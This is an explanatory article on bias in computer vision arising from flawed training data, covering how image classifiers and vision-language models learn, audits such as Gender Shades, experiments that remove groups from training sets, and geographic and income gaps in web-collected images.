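# Bias from flawed training data in computer vision, and the fairness principles companies use to address it

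## How image-labelling systems learn from examples, and what counts as bias

In February 2020, according to its *Vision release notes*, Google stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" in Cloud Vision, a service that describes photographs for other companies' software, citing its commitment to avoid unfair bias. Such bias is a wider problem in computer vision, the field that builds systems to extract information from images. Most of these systems learn from examples that people have collected and described. Where the examples leave some people out or describe them in stereotyped ways, the systems tend to do the same. Many companies have responded with fairness principles, which are published commitments to avoid unfair bias in their AI systems. These principles usually refer to sensitive characteristics, which are traits such as race, gender, income or belief that people consider unjust grounds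 for unequal treatment.

Image-labelling systems learn from training data, which consists of images and their labels or captions. A label is a word that a person or a system attaches to an image, such as "person" or "thermometer". Annotators are people who label images for training or testing. Cloud Vision is an image-labelling service, which returns labels for any image a developer sends it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar service called Rekognition, and Microsoft sells one called Image Analysis.

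### One photograph through the system

Google's instructions for developers include a sample photograph whose file is named after Setagaya, a ward of Tokyo. A computer represents the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. Rekognition works best with images of at least 640 by 480 pixels, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. An image of that size consists of 921,600 numbers, and none of them alone can show that it contains a street.

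A neural network processes these numbers through layers of arithmetic, each of which combines the results of the layer before. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as a row of windows or a lit sign. Programmers used to design these pattern detectors, or features, by hand, but now the network learns them from the training data. Companies publish few details of their own designs. In a standard design, the last step computes a weighted sum of the features for every label in the label vocabulary, which is the full set of labels the system can return, and converts each sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because each label gets a separate score, several can score high for the same picture.

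Google shows five results for the Setagaya photograph: "Street" at 0.873, "Snapshot" at 0.852, "Town" at 0.848, "Night" at 0.804 and "Alley" at 0.713. Which of these a user sees depends on the confidence threshold, the score above which a system returns a label. A threshold of 0.75 removes "Alley", and one of 0.85 leaves only "Street" and "Snapshot". Rekognition scores labels from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 55 according to AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for its labelling function, and 50 according to the company's FAQ. Developers can change the threshold, and AWS advises those whose applications are sensitive to wrong labels to set it higher. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong labels but also drops more right ones.

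The threshold matters for fairness because scores can be lower for some people than for others. If a system scores "bride" at 0.9 for a woman in a white wedding dress and 0.5 for a woman in a red one, applying a threshold of 0.6 to everyone removes the label only from the woman in red. AWS describes a confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct, but this holds only to the extent that new photographs resemble the ones the model's makers used to build and check it.

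### Training as the reduction of an average error

Before training, the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic) are more or less random, and so are its scores. Training compares the scores with the labels in the training data and changes the parameters to shrink the difference. Write xᵢ for the i-th training image, yᵢ for its labels, θ for the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) for the scores that the network gives the image, and ℓ for a penalty that grows as the scores move away from the labels. Over n images the average error is

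L(θ) = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

A common penalty for a correct label is the negative logarithm of its score. If "street" is correct, a score of 0.87 gives a penalty of 0.14, and a score of 0.10 gives a penalty of 2.30. The training program changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the average penalty, then repeats this many times with further images.

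Nothing in the formula refers to who is in the photograph. Every image has the same weight, 1/n, so a group's weight is simply its share of the images. With two groups, A and B, the same average becomes

L = (n_A/n) × L_A + (n_B/n) × L_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of images and L_A and L_B the average errors within each group. Take, as an invented case, 95 images of group A with an error of 2% and 5 images of group B with an error of 20%. The overall error is 2.9%, which looks respectable. Halving A's error would lower the total by 0.95 percentage points, while halving B's would lower it by only 0.5, even though B's error is ten times as high. A procedure that seeks the lowest average has more to gain from A.

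The conflict is often less severe than this arithmetic suggests, because a large network may fit nearly all of its training images from both groups. The gap then appears on new photographs, since the network has learned less about the variety within B from five examples than about the variety within A from ninety-five.

The formula also measures error against the labels yᵢ, even when they are wrong. If annotators labelled photographs of female doctors "nurse", the formula penalises the network for outputting "doctor", and training makes the network more likely to repeat the annotators' mistake.

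### Fixed vocabularies and free wording

A classifier of this kind has a fixed vocabulary of labels. Cloud Vision's vocabulary passed 10,000 entries in June 2017, and Microsoft describes its own as a set of thousands of objects, living things, scenery and actions. If an object has no entry, the system can only give it a broader label, give it a wrong one, or leave it out. An advantage of a fixed list is that outsiders can read it if the company publishes it, as AWS does, and the company can remove a word for every customer at once, although removing a word does not by itself change the features the network has learned.

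A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, and it can label or describe images in free wording. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the basis for much subsequent work. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training makes the lists for an image and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. The program still reduces an average error, but the correct answer is now whatever text someone on the web wrote next to the picture.

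To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes the labels as sentences and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the image's. *Cross-modality debiasing* (2024) gives an example for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which one prompt describes a photo of people with blond hair and the other a photo of people without it. No annotator has to prepare a "blond" category in advance, so whoever writes the prompts now chooses the categories, rather than the company that trains the model. Other vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, write a description or an answer instead of making this comparison.

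Models that aren't limited to a fixed list of labels can still learn bias from their examples. CLIP was trained on unfiltered web data, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) acknowledges that the model learned many social biases as a result. Without a fixed list, developers also can't remove an unwanted label by deleting it from the list.

Both kinds are common in products in 2026, but companies are moving towards vision-language models. Google still sells label detection through Cloud Vision and gave it a new model in August 2024. As of July 2026, Google's *Vision API deprecations* listed only celebrity recognition and a text reader for customers' own servers. Microsoft, by contrast, will shut down Image Analysis on 25 September 2028 and directs customers to GPT models, a managed generative service, and SigLIP, a CLIP-style model from Google.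 Consumer software also uses both kinds. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*, describes a search function that runs on Gemini models. A month later, Google promised an easier way for users to switch back to the older search, as reported in Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). A product with a fixed list of labels may not use an older classifier, since a company can also use a vision-language model to assign those labels.

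### Labels, traits and identities

News reports often fail to distinguish three tasks that produce different outputs and go wrong in different ways. General labelling returns words for anything in the picture, including people. Face analysis estimates a trait, such as gender or age, from a face. Face recognition determines whether two face images show the same person. It can compare two photographs, for instance to check an employee against a personnel file, or search for one face in a stored collection, which in Rekognition's video product can hold tens of millions of faces.

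A face analysis error assigns someone the wrong trait, while a face recognition error mistakes one person for another or fails to match a person with their own photograph. Evidence of bias in one task is therefore a reason to test the others, but it does not prove that they are biased too.

Companies also differ in which features they offer and how they group them. When Google (2015) launched Cloud Vision, the service could detect a face and estimate expressions such as joy and sorrow, but it did not support face recognition. The current format, set out in Google's *AnnotateImageResponse*, separates face results from general labels. Its face fields cover position, four emotions, image quality and headwear, but not gender. "Man" and "woman" came from the general labels. Rekognition, by contrast, includes gender in its face analysis.

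### Two kinds of bias

"Bias" in a labelling system can mean that the system makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. A system may miss a correct label or return a wrong one. The false positive rate measures the second kind of mistake, as the share of cases without a given property that the system wrongly labels as having it. If 1,000 photographs contain no weapon and the system labels 20 of them "weapon", the rate is 2%. An audit, a structured test of a system that is often run by outsiders, compares such figures across groups.

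"Bias" can also mean that labels demean or stereotype people, which can happen even when every label is accurate. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare image tags with the output of a car's obstacle detector. The detector's output only makes the car brake, but tags are mostly read by people, in photo search or in descriptions for blind users, so they express a view of what is important in the picture. Some systems tend to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their looks, which repeats a stereotype even though each tag may be correct. Another of the paper's examples is a photograph of suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are accurate but leave out that the women are campaigning for the right to vote.

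Katzman and colleagues call these representational harms because they affect a group's standing in society, whereas allocational harms deprive people of things like jobs or loans. They distinguish four types: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying. Demeaning includes tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", or applying "gorillas" to an image of Black people, as Google Photos did. The Google Photos label was also false, but a simple error count would give it the same weight as a stool labelled "chair". Erasing means failing to recognise people or things that belong to a group's identity, for instance by returning no "person" for someone in a hijab. A system that sorts faces into male and female reifies gender by presenting it as a fixed, two-valued property that anyone can see. On this view, the sorting does harm even where its answers appear to be right.

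A complaint closely related to reifying is that such systems deny people the chance to say for themselves who they are. Katzman and colleagues treat this as a harm to individuals that can contribute to the other four types, while *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which applies the scheme to free-form captions, counts it as a fifth type. The reason Google gave in 2020, that appearance does not reveal a person's gender, is an objection of this kind.

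The two meanings of bias overlap. A system that often misses the label "person" when the person wears a hijab has a higher error rate for Muslim women, and it also erases them. But the remedies can differ. Adding photographs of women to the training data may well reduce a system's mistakes about women, but whether a service should guess anyone's gender at all is a separate question.

### Where flawed data enter

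Flawed data can get into a system at five points:

- Choice of images: some groups or settings are scarce in the training data, which produces representation bias.
- Choice of categories: the vocabulary may, in an example from Katzman and colleagues, include "Bible" but neither "Quran" nor "Torah".
- Annotation: annotators attach labels that are wrong, loaded or uneven across groups, which produces label bias.
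- Co-occurrence: the model learns a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but is not what the label means, such as the grassland behind a cow in an example from Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*.
- Test data: if the images that developers use to check a system have the same gaps as the training images, the check will miss the failures.

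## Too few examples of some people: race, skin tone and gender

When a computer vision system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, the usual explanation is representation bias, meaning that the training data has too few photographs of those groups, and the usual remedy is to collect more. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers removed groups from training data. This sometimes did clear harm and sometimes made almost no difference, so the experiments support the explanation only in part.

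### How training on an average can fail a small group

Suppose that 90% of the training images show people from group A and 10% show people from group B, and that training can arrive at one of two rules for labelling them. Rule 1 errs on 2% of A and 30% of B. Rule 2 errs on 5% of A and 10% of B. Their average errors over all images are

Rule 1: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

Rule 2: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%

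Training that minimises the average error picks rule 1, although rule 1 makes three times as many mistakes about B as rule 2 does. If the two groups had equal weight, the average error would be 16% for rule 1 and 7.5% for rule 2, so training would pick rule 2.

Which rule training chooses depends on B's share of the images. If that share is p, the two rules have equal average error rates when 2(1 − p) + 30p = 5(1 − p) + 10p, which gives p = 3/23, or about 13%. Raising B's share from 10% to 12% would change nothing, but raising it to 14% would cut B's error rate from 30% to 10%. Real training chooses among a vast number of rules, so the change is usually more gradual, but there is no reason to expect each extra photograph to help by the same amount.

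The example also assumes that no rule works well for both groups. A third rule that erred on 2% of A and 10% of B would have an average error of 2.8%, and training would select it over the other two even if B's share were tiny. Large networks can often find such a rule if they have enough images of B to learn from. The number of images matters as well as the share, since 10% of a thousand images is 100 and 10% of a million is 100,000.

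### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence of unequal errors is the audit Buolamwini and Gebru reported in *Gender Shades* (2018). They first examined two benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing systems. IJB-A, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contained 500 public figures, and its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse. Adience had usable photographs of 2,194 people. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. In IJB-A, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women.

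Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by skin type instead of race because people of the same race can differ widely in skin colour, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk and which has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of the six types can apply to people whom others perceive as white. Buolamwini and Gebru treated types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because it is easy to be one type off when judging skin type from a photograph.

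"Gender Shades" built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It chose parliaments with a high proportion of women, in regions where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types. Of the members, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

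In April and May 2017 they ran these portraits through three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each classifier labeled faces as either "male" or "female". The table gives their error rates as percentages.

| Classifier | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
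| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Only IBM's classifier returned confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A developer who accepted only high-confidence results would therefore have discarded more of the results for these women.

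The error rates in the table vary with gender as well as skin tone. Face++ misclassified a slightly smaller share of darker-skinned men than of lighter-skinned men, but more than a third of darker-skinned women. Across all skin tones, it classified 21.3% of women as men and 0.7% of men as women. A shortage of women in the training data could cause this pattern, but so could a threshold that made the classifier output "male" too often.

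Another possible explanation was photo quality, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable quality and whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's classifier misidentified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is weak because there were only about 27 of them. But the classifier also made no errors on roughly 190 darker-skinned men, so poor portraits are an unlikely cause.

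The audit measured how often the classifiers failed but could not establish why. None of the three companies disclosed its training data, and the skin-tone figures for IJB-A and Adience describe public test sets, which may not resemble that data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data, but they could not check this.

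The audit tested only gender classification, and its results do not cover face recognition or general image labels like those Cloud Vision returns. It did not include Google, which had no public gender classifier to test. The portraits were posed and mostly well lit, so error rates on everyday photographs would probably have been higher. Because the classifiers offered only two answers, the audit could not measure how they treated people who identify as neither men nor women. Vendors retrained their systems afterwards, so the error rates describe older versions.

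### The difficulty of measuring skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not how it looks in a photograph. Researchers increasingly use the Monk Skin Tone scale instead, which has ten tones based on visible colour. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One expert labelled everyone, and two more annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the people as a check. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Lighting is a large part of the difficulty, because a person with the darkest tone, 10, can look like a 3 under intense light.

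Matias and colleagues then trained a model to estimate skin tone and ran it on widely used collections of face photographs. None had a substantial proportion of people with tones 6 to 10, not even FairFace and FACET, which researchers designed with fairness in mind. The exact proportions are unreliable, because on FACET's photographs the model found the right tone only 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time. But such errors alone seem unlikely to explain a shortage across half the scale in every collection. Developers who train on these collections probably start with much the same imbalance that Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2017.

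### Equal numbers without equal accuracy

Scarcity doesn't fully explain unequal accuracy. Two sets of experiments show that a training set with equal numbers from each group often doesn't produce equal accuracy.

Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* describes gender classifiers that researchers in the United States built to count men and women in news photographs and search results. The researchers assembled eight training sets of the same size, each with as many women as men. Seven sets each drew on a single collection of photographs, and the eighth mixed all seven collections. The model trained on the mixed set identified gender correctly in 87% of test images, compared with 74% to 82% for the others. Variety therefore improved accuracy even though the number of training images stayed the same. The test somewhat favoured the mixed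 set, because the test images came from the same seven collections.

All eight models were better at identifying one gender than the other, even though their training data had as many women as men. Six of them, including the one with the mixed training set, were better at identifying men. Pew Research Center gives the example of a model with an overall accuracy of 76% that correctly identifies 93% of men but only 60% of women. The researchers could not say why some models did better on men and others on women. They used relatively few images and started from networks that others had already trained, so larger systems may behave differently.

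*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how the number of people in each group affects face recognition. The training data contained about 28,000 people in four groups of equal size, which the dataset calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A model trained on this data was right on 96.67% of photo pairs for the Caucasian group, 94.88% for the Indian, 94.22% for the Asian and 93.38% for the African.

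The researchers then removed a random half of one group at a time, 3,500 people, and retrained the model. Accuracy for the African group fell to 91.92% when that group was halved, and each of the other groups lost between 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points when halved. Group size therefore affects accuracy, but it accounts for less than the 3.3-point gap that already existed when the groups were equal in size. The Caucasian group still had the highest accuracy, 95.60%, after losing half its people.

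Accuracy also depended on which people remained. Neto and colleagues used a second model to score how clearly each person belonged to their labelled group. When they kept the 3,500 African people with the lowest scores, accuracy for the group dropped to 89.95%, compared with 92.78% when they kept those with the highest. A headcount can therefore overstate how well a dataset covers a group. The scores are a rough guide, though, because they reflect how easily a model can sort faces into the dataset's own categories, and some low-scoring people may have the wrong label. Small differences may also be due to chance, since removing 1,000 people at random from the whole dataset raised accuracy for the African group by 0.4 points.

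It is unclear why a gap remains when groups are equally represented. One possible cause is the quality of the photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. Photographs of darker-skinned people may therefore contain less usable detail, a problem that more photographs of the same quality would not fully solve.

### Removing whole groups from the training data

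Halving a group still leaves thousands of examples. Other researchers have gone further and left a group out altogether.

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) did this for face detection, the task of finding the faces in a picture. Detection comes before face analysis and face recognition, since a system can't analyse or recognise a face it has missed. One annotator recorded the perceived ethnicity and sex of the people in 16,256 photographs from a standard collection. About 71% of the entries were for white people. The researchers then trained a common detector, YOLOv5, several times, leaving out a different group each time. They kept the training sets equal in size and always used the same test set, whose photographs were equally difficult for each group. The table shows the percentage of faces the detector found, averaged over three training runs.

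| Left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black faces | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian faces | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

A detector trained without Asian faces found them at least as often as the other two detectors did, and the same was true of Indian faces. What the detector learned from other groups' faces evidently carried over. But leaving out Black faces lowered the share of them that the detector found by 2 to 3 points relative to the other two versions. It also widened the spread between groups, raising the standard deviation of the four groups' detection rates from 2.4 points with the full data to 3.3.

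Scarcity explains that drop, but not the other results in the table. Black faces had the lowest detection rate in every version, even when the training data included them. White people, by far the largest group, were detected less often than Asian and Indian people. The differences are small and rest on three runs and one person's judgement of ethnicity, so the ranking of the White, Asian and Indian groups may not be meaningful.

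The same researchers repeated the experiment by sex. Trained on the full data, the detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. Leaving men out of the training data lowered the rate for men to 71.1% and raised it for women to 78.8%. Leaving women out lowered the rate for women to 74.5% and left it almost unchanged for men, at 73.1%. By the researchers' measure, the detector trained without women was the fairest of the three because it had the smallest gap, yet it was worse for women and no better for men. Making groups more equal by worsening results for the better-served group, without helping the other, is called levelling down.

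Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the proportions of men and women in smaller steps. They trained a standard network to separate malignant from benign skin lesions in close-up photographs. They made seven training sets of about the same size, ranging from only men to only women, each with as many malignant as benign lesions. The test set was half men and half women. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The overall AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

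The model did better on men when women made up 25% or less of the training data, and about equally well on both sexes when the numbers were equal, as the scarcity explanation predicts. But it also did equally well on both when men made up only 25% or even 5% of the data, and it did better on women only when there were no men at all.

Age followed a different pattern. The researchers divided patients into five age groups, from 50 and under to 81 and over, and used training sets with mostly younger patients, an even spread of ages, or mostly older patients. The model was most accurate for the youngest group every time, even when that group supplied only 5% of the images and the oldest supplied 35%. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin. If so, collecting more images of older patients would only partly close the gap. The training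 set with mostly older patients was about half the size of the one with mostly younger patients, which makes the comparison less exact.

The study did not vary skin tone, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. When they tried the models on photographs from Brazil and Italy, accuracy fell and the differences between the sexes changed. Dataset size may also matter. The researchers cite an earlier evaluation of a commercial skin-cancer classifier that showed no significant difference between the sexes, even though its training data came mostly from men. That classifier was trained on more than 150,000 images, whereas each of their own sets had about 4,400. This is consistent with the point about absolute numbers, since a minority share of a very large dataset may still contain enough examples.

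### When adding people helps little or does harm

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the scarcity explanation in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. Five datasets were tables of facts about people, such as census records. The other two were a set of chest X-rays, where the disadvantaged group was women, and Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions, where the disadvantaged group was patients with the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types.

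They measured the gap in true positive rates, which is

gap = (share of real cases found in the advantaged group) − (share of real cases found in the disadvantaged group)

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept everyone in the training data but introduced label bias. They relabeled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases, for instance women whose X-rays showed disease, as negative. The table gives the resulting gaps for the two image datasets in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

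| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays: men minus women | Skin conditions: lighter minus darker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 80% of the group removed | 3 | 11 |
| Whole group removed | 6 | 11 |
| 20% of the group's positive labels changed | 9 | 16 |
| All of the group's positive labels changed | 48 | 28 |

In both datasets, mislabelling a fifth of the group's positive cases did more damage than removing the group entirely. Results on tabular data were similar, and a small number of examples was enough to prevent most of the harm. In a task that predicted income from census data, the gap between men and women was 8 points with all the data and 9 after the researchers removed 80% of the women. It rose to 21 only when they removed all the women.

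Label bias does so much damage because a model can often infer which group a person belongs to from features that Ceccon and colleagues call proxies. A model could infer a patient's sex almost perfectly from the chest X-rays. If the training data record many sick women as healthy, such a model can learn to require stronger signs of disease in women than in men. If the training data contain no women, the model applies to women what it learned from men. Adding women with biased labels to such data can therefore make the results for women worse.

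The evidence that including a group with biased labels does harm is weak for images. With 20% of the positive labels changed, the gap was 5 points (±8) smaller when darker-skinned patients were left out than when they were included. In the X-ray data, including women narrowed the gap by 3 points despite the biased labels. The clearest cases of harm from inclusion came from tabular data.

The finding that scarcity matters little also needs qualifying for skin tone. Fitzpatrick17k's lighter group included type IV, which Buolamwini and Gebru counted as darker, so the model was still trained on images of some brown skin even when the whole darker group was removed. On a second measure, which also counts false alarms, removing the darkest-skinned patients had a small but statistically significant effect. The model went from 1 point more accurate for them to 3 points less accurate.

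The two accounts are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Scarcity harms a group when what the model learns from other groups does not carry over to it, as with Black faces in the detection experiment or women's skin lesions in a dataset of men. The harm is greatest when the group is missing entirely or the whole dataset is small. When the learning does carry over, as it did for Asian and Indian faces, extra images of the group add little. If the labels for a group are biased, their quality can matter more than the number of images, since every additional mislabelled image trains the model to make the same mistake.

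An outsider who finds a gap in a commercial system usually can't tell which of these causes produced it, because the company keeps its training data private. The company can find out by repeating the removal experiments on its own data, but it needs test images of each group with labels it can trust. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers who have only a few well-labelled images of a disadvantaged group use them for testing before training. They also warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

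## Nationality, income, disability and religion: who and what the images leave out

The fairness principle that Google cited in 2020 covers nationality, income, ability and belief as well as race and gender. In photographs, these characteristics often show in objects such as a charcoal stove, a guide cane or a turban, rather than in faces. A shortage of training data for one group does the most harm when a model can't apply what it learned from other groups. This is likely to happen with objects, since a model learns little about an unwrapped bar of soap from thousands of pictures of pump bottles.

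### How web collection selects countries and households

Most large collections of training images come from the web. A photograph gets into one only if somebody takes it, posts it where a crawler can find it and puts text beside it. Developers then decide which languages to keep and which image-text pairs are good enough.

The losses at each stage multiply. In an invented example, households in region A post ten photographs each, 80% of these have English captions, and half of those pass a quality check, so four photographs per household reach the training data. Households in region B post two each, 10% of these have English captions, and 30% of those pass, so an average of 0.06 photographs per household reach the training data. Region A's households post five times as many photographs as region B's, but contribute about 67 times as many to the training data.

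In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2017) studied where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Many developers used these two public collections for training. The researchers tried to infer each picture's country from its web address and the text around it, which worked for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images and a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million. Among the pictures they could place, the United States supplied about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images, while China supplied 1% in each collection and India about 2%.

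The image collections used to train vision-language models are far larger but skewed in the same way. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify countries from captions in three of these collections, covering 20 everyday subjects such as houses, kitchens and roads. Among English captions that gave a location, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, all of Africa for 3.8% and all of South America for 1.8%. A country's share was closely correlated with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation with population was only 0.26 in the one collection for which the paper reports it. Shares also varied with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% in Spanish captions.

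These shares are based on fewer than half of the captions, because 55% to 58% gave no location. More than 80% of kitchen captions gave none, so the method reveals least about the indoor scenes where a household's income is likely to show. A high count also doesn't guarantee variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are mostly of mountains, scenic views and bridges.

Language also limited which images entered older collections. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) reports that their makers usually began with a list of English words and searched sites such as Flickr for images with matching tags. Some clothes, festivals and household items have no English name to search for. Even when a translation exists, it can bring up different pictures. Searching Flickr for "wedding" in English and then in Hindi returned visibly different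 ceremonies.

### Bridegrooms, soap and spices

Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of bridegrooms from a community they belonged to. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour, though it labelled some "vestment" or "academic gown". The researchers checked which pixels had most influenced the result and were surprised to find that they were always in the face, not the clothes.

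A second classifier, trained on Open Images, scored bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan lower and less consistently than those from the United States and Australia. A single confidence threshold would therefore remove the label "bridegroom" more often from the Ethiopian and Pakistani men. The test may understate the problem because the people in Hyderabad used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so they may never have seen the pictures that are hardest to classify.

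DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial object-recognition services on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs that records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries, and they kept 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of object. In February 2019 they ran these through the services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with one model trained only on public data. They counted an answer as correct if annotators thought any of a system's first five labels matched the object.

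All six systems recognized objects more accurately in richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for objects in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. Because income varies with country, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that poverty affects accuracy separately from geography.

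In one example, a photograph showed soap in a Nepalese home with a monthly income of $288. Every system's first label was "food", and Microsoft's also returned "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". A photograph of soap in a British home with a monthly income of $1,890 received better labels, but more because of the room than the soap. IBM's service returned "soap dispenser", while the other four commercial services returned labels such as "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory". Google's service labelled a photograph of spices from the United States "spice rack" and one from the Philippines "plastic bottle".

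DeVries and colleagues attribute such failures to objects that look different and to objects that appear in different places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The change of place matters because models learn spurious correlations. A model that has learned to expect a toothbrush beside a basin loses a useful clue when there is no basin.

The annotators all lived in the United States and may have misjudged some labels for unfamiliar objects, although they could see the photographs. The results describe the services as they were in early 2019.

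### Whether more data closes the income gap

Vision-language models learn from billions of captions instead of a fixed list of words, but developers commonly keep only the English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filtering. At Google DeepMind, they trained three versions of SigLIP, Google's CLIP-style model, on 10 billion image-text pairs each. The first was trained only on images with English captions, the second on images with captions in all languages, and the third on the same images as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. The table gives the percentage of images that each version labelled correctly, averaged over three training runs.

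| Captions in the training data | Dollar Street objects | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5 | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| All languages | 48.8 | 46.2 | 66.8 |
| All languages, translated into English | 50.0 | 49.5 | 68.2 |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. On Dollar Street, it was right for 29.9% of pictures from homes with monthly incomes under $200 and 62.4% of those from homes with monthly incomes over $1,998. Training on translated worldwide captions narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Overall accuracy rose, and poorer households gained the most, but accuracy fell for North American and European images.

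The ImageNet column helps explain why the English filter became standard. The filter raises scores on ImageNet, one of the benchmarks that developers most often report. Pouget and colleagues partly resolved the conflict by training a model first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data. This kept the ImageNet score and still raised landmark accuracy from 44% to over 45.5%. The reverse order worked less well.

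Removing the filter without translating the captions made almost no difference on Dollar Street. The test uses English labels, so a model that has learned about an object from Swahili captions may not connect it with the English word.

If filtering is part of the problem, collecting far more unfiltered data might solve it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest earlier collections. They also trained models on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model trained on the smallest sample processed each pair about 100 times. The table shows percentage accuracy on Dollar Street for the largest of their three model sizes.

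| Pairs in the training data | Homes under $200 a month | Homes over $1,998 a month | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.3 | 64.5 | 32.2 |
| 10 billion | 33.9 | 66.9 | 33.0 |
| 100 billion | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 |

A hundredfold increase in data did little to narrow the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes. The gap grew slightly in the medium-sized model, from 29.7 to 30.4 points. It shrank from 32.5 to 29.0 in the smallest, but about one point of that came from lower accuracy for the richest homes. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparity, but their figures on household income give this little support. Scale did reduce disparity on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of 40 common types of object from six world regions. The largest model's gap between its best and worst region fell from 3.6 to 2.7 points, and its accuracy on African images rose from 91.5%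 to 93.6%.

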